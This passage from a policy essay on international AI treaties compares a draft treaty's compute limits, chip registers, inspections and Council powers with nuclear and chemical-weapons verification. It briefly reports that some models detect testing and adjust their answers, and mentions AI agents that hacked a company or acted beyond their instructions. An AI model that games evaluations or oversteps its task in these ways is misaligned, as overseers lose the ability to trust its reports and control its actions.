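These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, and the authority could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, the draft controls the chips. Any linked group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

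10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

An undeclared group of chips at the limit could therefore reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level.

Each member would have 120 days to give the authority a register of its larger chip clusters, listing their location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The authority would also monitor the factories that make AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell such chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a strong reason to join.

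The supply of new chips is relatively easy to watch, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Finding chips already in circulation is much harder. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A limit of 16 is well below what inspectors could expect to detect on their own, so the draft also relies on sales records, police work and informants.

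### Inspectors, researchers and informants

Inspectors could stay permanently at declared sites. They could install cameras, measure the power supply and rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. If the authority could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence data centres could receive less intrusive checks, which Scher and colleagues admit might look unfair.

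The draft treaty goes beyond hardware because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread over many sites, and faster AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the authority classed as banned.

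The research ban is probably the weakest and most intrusive part of the scheme. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and the authority could track where people with relevant skills work. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. It concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could still work on an unfamiliar approach without anyone noticing.

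Another weakness of the draft has grown since it was written. The draft would let existing models keep running, because in August 2025 it was not clear that they could speed up AI research very much. A year later IFP, a Washington think tank, was urging the US government to plan for automated AI research. If existing models can do that work, inspectors would have to check what people use them for, which, according to the draft, is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

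Much of the authority's information would come from national intelligence agencies. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. The authority would pass everything it learned, including members' declarations, to the United States and China unfiltered. Other members would have no right to this information and would see only what the authority chose to share. Governments that remember how the United States reportedly used the inspectors in Iraq might well hesitate to sign.

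### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the treaty, at first with only two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, and could recall them. Both governments would have to consent to any action, and either could veto the staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that these two countries lead in AI, and they expect the Council to admit other powerful states.

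Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. The draft reverses this rule and requires both members of its own Council, the United States and China, to approve an inspection, even when one of them is under suspicion. Each could therefore block inspections on its own soil, while every other member would have to accept what the two agreed on.

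The two governments would have other protections against each other. Their inspectors would have to approve any medium-sized training run, and each government would keep its own intelligence operation. The draft assumes that neither would accept less control, which may be realistic. But if one government hid a data centre and the other found out, the treaty's inspectors could not go there without the permission of the government that hid it.

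The Council would also decide whether a member has broken the treaty. It could then order extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. Here too, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

Individual governments might assign blame before the Council did. A member with "credible evidence" that anyone was trying to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The member should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, limit its action to what is necessary and publish its reasons. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could veto any criticism.

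The proposal states the threat of force openly, on the reasoning that a clear threat deters better than an implied one. It bases the threat on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", so treating a training run as grounds for force would stretch it a long way, especially against a country that had never signed the AI treaty.

### Changing the rules, and leaving

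If delay would create a security risk, the draft would let the Director-General immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. The staff could also revise definitions and inspection methods through the ordinary process, but either Council member could veto those revisions.

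Changing the treaty's main articles would require only the Council's agreement. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. A country could therefore join under one set of obligations and later be bound by stricter ones that the United States and China had agreed between themselves. Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention's amendment rule nor the optional Additional Protocol allows this.

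Scher and colleagues' reason for this is that a ratification process lasting years would be useless if a new technique suddenly made training much cheaper. But the Council could also use the procedure outside emergencies, to change an article's purpose or how the authority is governed.

The thresholds will need to change. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, calls its own thresholds guesses and suggests that such details might not belong in the treaty. It cites the NPT, which left such details to separate safeguards agreements.

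A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and after leaving it would still be exposed to protective actions. A small country might have to comply, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China surrender their chips, and the draft acknowledges that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. The draft mentions, but does not adopt, a remedy in which the two powers would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

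The paper acknowledges that no government is ready to sign the full agreement. It suggests getting there in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

### Lighter proposals

Other plans would let companies keep building more powerful models under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This is a strong power, but the network would use it in response to particular risks, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban almost everything above their limit from the start.

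In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that limits on developing and releasing frontier systems can be verified, reported and independently audited. The first argument depends heavily on the second, because restraint looks much less rational to a government that cannot tell whether its rival is cheating.

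The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks is a more limited proposal, from the think tank Strategic Foresight Group. States would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. Greminger, who heads a security policy centre in Geneva, called it "a rather light form of regulation" at its launch in July 2026. He thinks rivals could cooperate simply because they fear the same dangers.

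Some groups want national action first. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls on every country to license AI companies and keep those that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and faster work on verification technology. Neither proposal requires a treaty, and both would help build the expertise an international inspectorate would need.

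The table compares the two treaty proposals with the access that companies already grant.

| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Access granted by companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers or states declare? | Chip clusters above 16 H100s, chip transfers and training above 10²² operations | Development above a compute threshold | Whatever the company agrees to show |
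| Who may enter, and where? | Inspectors at declared sites; elsewhere only if the Executive Council agrees | Auditors, to examine models, security and management | Evaluators the company has chosen, within agreed limits |
| Who assigns blame? | The Council by consensus, though a member may act first on its own evidence | The network of safety institutes judges whether risks are acceptable | Evaluators publish findings, with some redactions |
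| Who can expand the mandate? | The Council alone; the Director-General for 30 days in an emergency | Meant to adapt to new research; negotiators would settle the procedure | The company |
| How does a state leave? | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its large chip clusters | Negotiators would settle this | No state is bound |

Most of these plans leave the central decisions to governments, officials or companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of national governments and the leading AI companies, that would give ordinary people a direct say in how fast AI advances. The assembly could make limits on AI more legitimate than a deal between two governments would, but someone would still have to inspect data centres to check that developers were complying.

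## Would an AI authority's powers grow in the same way, and what could keep them in check?

An AI authority would probably start with fewer powers than its supporters want, as the IAEA did. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete system early and giving it flexible authority, so that states can close the gaps quickly when they find the political will. The paper compares the inspection systems behind three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure and had grown out of weaker ones. The two superpowers, for instance, let inspectors check intermediate-range missiles before they let them check long-range ones.

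A government worried about mission creep would read that advice as a warning, because it would be joining a modest inspectorate whose designers already had a bigger one in mind. Flexibility can also weaken inspections, and Baker notes that negotiators of the 1971 nuclear text feared governments would use it that way. The clean record goes back only to the late 1990s, when the Additional Protocol came into use, and any violations that stayed secret would be missing from it.

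### Which methods would carry over?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asks whether each could have an AI equivalent, discussing three in detail. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

Krawec rates a public database as the most feasible option. The IAEA's version collects news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts then correct the tags. An AI version could follow model releases, patents and chip shipments, and researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting comes next. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing what a new model can do and how they tested it, and they could add known cases of misuse or fuller test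 results. Krawec rates a hardware inventory lowest. Data centre operators would confidentially list their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and an authority would need the power to demand those lists.

Unfortunately, the inventory is also the closest equivalent to nuclear material accounting. A developer could leave anything it wanted to hide out of a voluntary report, and a public database would contain only what had leaked or been visible from outside.

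However, states have accepted more awkward disclosures than a list of chips. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. This kind of managed access might also suit a data centre full of trade secrets. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. But the scheme also depends on built-in mechanisms for checking how the chips have been used while preserving privacy, which engineers still had to develop when Baker wrote.

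Backovsky and Bryson argue in *Going Nuclear?* that all computing is physical and needs space, energy and machines. They are replying to critics of the nuclear comparison, who sometimes object that software is too intangible to inspect. Their reply works well for training, which at the largest scale takes thousands of specialised chips, but less well for a finished model.

Arms control treaties also offer some guidance on who should inspect. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors in 47% of cases, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often. For AI, the paper proposes continuous monitoring of electricity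 use, chip exports and cloud computing, with site visits as a backup.

### What has no nuclear equivalent?

An inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without knowing how to build a bomb. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that AI abilities cannot be checked in a comparable way. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one. The testers may also need to be as capable as the system they test. Some models can tell when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in research Rost cites, and adjust their answers.

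Rost is right about abilities, but an authority could instead limit the resources needed to develop them. Nuclear inspectors measure plutonium, not a government's skill at designing weapons, and draft AI treaties similarly limit chips and arithmetic operations. This approach is less reliable for AI because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be roughly enough for a bomb in ten years.

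Copying is a harder problem. Material accounting works because plutonium missing from one place has to be somewhere else. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original, and inspectors will find nothing missing. An authority could keep accounts of chips, but those would not reveal where copies of the models had gone.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also stress that the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. Sarin is an extreme example, since uranium and chlorine do have civilian uses. But a nuclear or chemical inspector can learn a good deal from a sample. A rack of chips looks the same whatever it is running, so an AI inspector has to examine the work itself, which belongs to a company or its customers.

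The OPCW already inspects commercial chemical plants, so private ownership alone need not keep inspectors out. But treaties bind governments, which may need new laws to open private premises. Baker records that some states doubted whether their constitutions would let them grant the access proposed for the Additional Protocol.

AI companies can also outbid an inspectorate for staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Paying that many people $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, not counting travel.

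### A hidden training run

Suppose that an AI treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and lets inspectors visit only declared data centres. An engineer then tells a newspaper that a company trained a banned model in an undeclared warehouse with 1,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty uses the same limit, were unsure whether inspectors could find a site of that size. At half their top speed, the chips perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second:

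10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

The run finished long before anyone outside heard about it. Public tracking might not have helped, because in September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. That leaves a lot of places to search, though the rest of the computing power is not necessarily secret. The government of the country where the warehouse stands denies the story and refuses to let inspectors in, pointing out that the treaty mentions only declared sites.

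The authority's board could respond first, by reinterpreting the treaty. Its staff would argue, as supporters of the broad reading did at the IAEA, that a duty to check declarations includes a duty to check that nothing is missing from them. The board could then let the staff use satellite images, electricity data and records of chip sales. It could also ask members to declare a data centre before building it, and rule that a declared site includes every building inside its fence, a rule that would have helped at Tuwaitha. These steps would make the next warehouse easier to find. But no board could plausibly read "declared" to mean "undeclared", so inspectors still couldn't enter this one.

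Members could instead negotiate an optional protocol that let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. The inspectors' legal position would be strong, because each government that joined, and in many countries its parliament, would have agreed to the new right. But the government with the warehouse could decline to sign. Its refusal might look suspicious if nearly everyone else had joined, but it would prove little, since Brazil and Egypt have stayed out of the nuclear Protocol for reasons of their own.

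A majority vote could produce a quicker result if the treaty, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, let the full membership delegate new tasks to the staff. Two thirds of those voting could then order an investigation over the accused government's objections. Investigators could interview the engineer, trace the chips through sales records and examine the model if someone leaked a copy, but they still could not enter the warehouse. The OPCW's investigators worked on Syria for more than five years before any of them entered the country, yet in that time they named its air force as responsible for chemical attacks. Such a published finding is probably the most the AI authority could achieve, and the accused government would dispute its legality.

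If the warehouse were in the United States or China, even a successful vote would be doubtful, because many members would depend on the accused country for chips or AI services.

The treaty's founders could avoid much of this by including a right to inspect undeclared sites from the start, but they would also have to make sure that someone used it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments do not request challenge inspections against a state with a powerful protector, so they want unusual patterns in computing data to trigger inspections automatically. Protectors cannot be the whole explanation, since no member has publicly requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection against any state. An automatic trigger would still spare governments from making the accusation. It would be hard to set, however, because a sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many compliant data centres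 and a lax one would miss a site with 1,000 chips.

### How long would each route take?

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which sent inspectors into Iraq, in April 1991. The IAEA's Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997, 73 months later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. At that rate:

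73 ÷ 9 ≈ 8.1 doublings, or growth of about 270-fold

The table applies the same rate to some quicker changes.

| Change | Starting point | Months taken | Growth in quarterly AI computing sales over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board asks for earlier design reports | Resolution 687, April 1991 | 10 | About 2-fold |
| OPCW members vote for attribution | Joint Investigative Mechanism closes, November 2017 | 7 | About 1.7-fold |
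| OPCW investigators start work | The same | 19 | About 4-fold |
| IAEA Board approves the Protocol's model text | Resolution 687, April 1991 | 73 | About 270-fold |

The 270-fold figure is not a forecast. Epoch AI reports that growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending the same calculation to the end of 2010, when about 100 states had a Protocol in force, gives growth of more than 70 million-fold, which is absurd. But the problem does not depend on the exact rate. If sales doubled only every 18 months, they would still grow about 17-fold while diplomats agreed on a model text, and states would then have to ratify it one by one.

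The chemical weapons inspectors have had an easier time, because their 1997 procedures still largely work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI abilities change on a cycle of six to 24 months, so inspection methods would need constant revision. Baker's history of the IAEA suggests how to organise those revisions. Changes that a majority could adopt, such as new inspection technology, came years before wider access for inspectors, which national legislatures had to ratify. Members of an AI authority will therefore be tempted to make as many changes as they can by majority vote.

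### Who names the party behind an AI incident?

At the OPCW, one team establishes whether someone used a chemical weapon and another may establish who did it. Investigations of harm done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would be harder to divide this way. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer's identity was at least known. But an agent could also shut down a hospital's computers in Kenya using a model that anyone can download, while running on servers in Ireland that a customer rented with a stolen card.

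To establish what happened, investigators would need logs from the hospital and the company that owns the servers. They would have to work out which model was running, what instructions it had received, and whether it followed them. Until they had done this, nobody could decide whether to blame the customer, the server company, the developer or a government that had hired the customer. If the agent did something nobody had asked for, the cause might be carelessness rather than an attack.

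The OPCW's arrangements would not fit this case well. As the victim, Kenya could ask for help identifying the culprit, but most of the evidence would be on a private company's machines in Ireland. An AI treaty would need to make companies keep logs for a fixed time and hand them over when the victim's government asked. That would be expensive, and investigators could see a great deal of ordinary customers' activity.

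Physical evidence would also rule out fewer suspects. Almost anyone could have used a freely downloadable model, which makes it more like the tear gas in Ukraine than the helicopters in Syria.

An authority could reasonably let its technical staff report which model acted, where it ran and under whose account, and leave governments or courts to decide who is legally responsible. The staff would need a stated standard of proof, such as the OPCW team's "reasonable grounds to believe", and freedom to report that they did not know. When a developer is under suspicion, its logs should not be the only evidence. The dispute over Douma also suggests that investigators should publish the views of any consulted experts who disagreed with their findings.

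If the founders leave attribution out, members may later have the same argument that divided the OPCW in 2018, probably in the middle of a crisis. Settling it at the start would be better, but governments that expect to be accused will resist.

### Too weak to act, or strong enough to abuse?

Wasil and colleagues found many weaknesses in the five security regimes they compared. One of these regimes is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology. It makes every decision by consensus, and Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods. The other members have no formal way to expel Russia, and because of the obstruction, some governments have adopted separate controls outside the arrangement. If an AI authority needed every member's agreement to revise a compute limit, the limit could be out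 of date within a couple of years.

The case for a powerful authority is that the world could tolerate very little failure. If one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe everywhere, an inspectorate that most states obeyed would not be enough, because a single holdout could still build the model. Governments also could not safely wait until the danger was obvious, since they might then have only weeks to do what normally takes years. This reasoning is valid if AI is that dangerous, but governments disagree about whether it is. It also sets no obvious limit on the authority's powers. As training becomes cheaper, it would justify inspecting smaller and smaller computers, until the authority was watching nearly everyone.

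The economist Bryan Caplan has long worried about that kind of outcome. He wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In a preview on Econlib (2005), Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and life in China became more normal after Mao. He feared that a future regime might last if it solved the problem of succession or governed the whole world. As 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his reasoning, people living under a world regime would have no freer country to compare it with.

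Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over this, but that exaggerated fears of doomsday might provide the excuse for creating such a government. He argued that people who want to unite the world against a threat should therefore consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat".

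An inspectorate has far less power than a world government would. The OPCW, for example, has no police. But an authority that watched data centres continuously and could order operators to switch them off would have more power over ordinary business and communication than any uranium inspector ever had. If it also stopped everyone except one or two governments from building powerful AI, those governments could use their systems to monitor and control other people while the inspectors protected their monopoly.

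The histories of the IAEA and the OPCW include reports that a powerful member used inspectors as cover for espionage in Iraq, but no case of staff seizing power. Capture by a government is therefore a more realistic danger for an AI authority than a power grab by its staff. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would increase that danger by sending everything the authority learned to Washington and Beijing.

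An independent staff offers some protection. Backovsky and Bryson credit much of the IAEA's success to a secretariat insulated enough from politics to act as an honest broker. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, by then its Director General, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. His independence preserved the agency's credibility but did not prevent the invasion. An independent staff is also harder for members to correct when it is wrong.

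Both fears could come true at once. An authority might be unable to inspect a superpower and still be strong enough to intimidate a small country.

### What could a charter say about new powers?

Governments may have to write the rules in a hurry. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious. Few negotiators will then want to spend time on limits to the authority's future growth. The history of the two agencies gives some idea of what such limits would achieve and what drawbacks each would have.

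A charter could require two thirds of all members, not just of those voting, to approve any new power. Neither the OPCW's attribution decision nor its suspension of Syria's rights would have passed under that rule. The rule would protect governments much better from unwanted obligations, but with it the OPCW would probably never have named the Syrian air force as responsible for chemical attacks. If a single objection could block a change, as it can for amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government suspected of a violation could block the power needed to investigate it.

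A lower threshold for technical updates makes sense, but few numbers in an AI treaty are merely technical. Cutting a limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² would bring training runs a hundred times smaller under control. Rost describes how the US Food and Drug Administration handles a related problem by letting makers of AI-based medical devices agree in advance on the changes they may make without a new authorisation. A treaty could similarly let the board move a limit by up to a factor of ten and require a full vote for anything larger. The permitted range would be a guess, though, and one new training method could make it useless.

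**Optional protocols** guarantee that no state faces a new inspection right without accepting it. They are slow, and the governments that inspectors most want to visit can stay out. Members could reward states for joining, as the IAEA and the OPCW do when they help members with peaceful nuclear technology and chemistry. Access to advanced chips would be a powerful reward, but if members sold them only to states that had joined, few countries with AI ambitions would regard the protocol as optional.

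How well an expiry date works depends on who has to approve the renewal. A single country's veto ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism. An AI charter could let unusual powers lapse after five years unless a majority of members renewed them. It could also let investigators finish any case they had opened, so that governments would not decide the investigators' future while waiting for their report. Even so, experienced staff might leave before each vote, and a cheat might wait for the power to lapse.

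The whole treaty could also be temporary. Wasil argues that AI agreements should delay advanced AI to allow time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, but not forever. A fixed end date would reassure people who fear a permanent regime, but nobody can know how long the research will take.

A government may accept a report that a banned training run took place but reject the same report if it names an ally. Separating fact-finding from attribution therefore protects the inspectors' reputation, but it also delays attribution. In Syria, almost two and a half years passed between the closure of the Joint Investigative Mechanism and the next international report that named an attacker.

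**Court review.** Russia could not force a court to hear its objections to the 2018 vote. An AI charter could create a tribunal to decide whether the authority had exceeded its powers, and open it to companies as well as governments, since inspectors would often be entering private property. Inspections should not have to stop during a case, because the operator of the warehouse with 1,000 chips needed only 12 days. A later ruling could order compensation or make the authority delete data, but inspectors would still know what they had seen. Governments might also lose good cases because they would not show secret evidence to a judge.

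**Budget control.** Blocking the OPCW's whole budget to stop it from attributing chemical attacks would also have stopped ordinary inspections. An AI authority's charter could fund routine inspections automatically and make members vote separately on money for each new power. Members could then stop a power they no longer trusted without disrupting the authority's other work. They could also quietly block a useful power by never funding it. The biggest contributors would have the most influence, so the charter might cap each country's share of the budget and have the other members pay more.

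None of these rules limits what the authority may do with information it already holds, which is central to the fear of tyranny. A charter could restrict inspectors to data about chips and training runs, set a date for deleting it, and forbid them to pass the raw data to any government. The IAEA has kept secrets fairly well. In a 1998 report that Baker quotes, the agency said it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information by its staff. But governments that could not see the evidence would have to trust the inspectors' conclusions, and the United States and China may be unwilling to do so.
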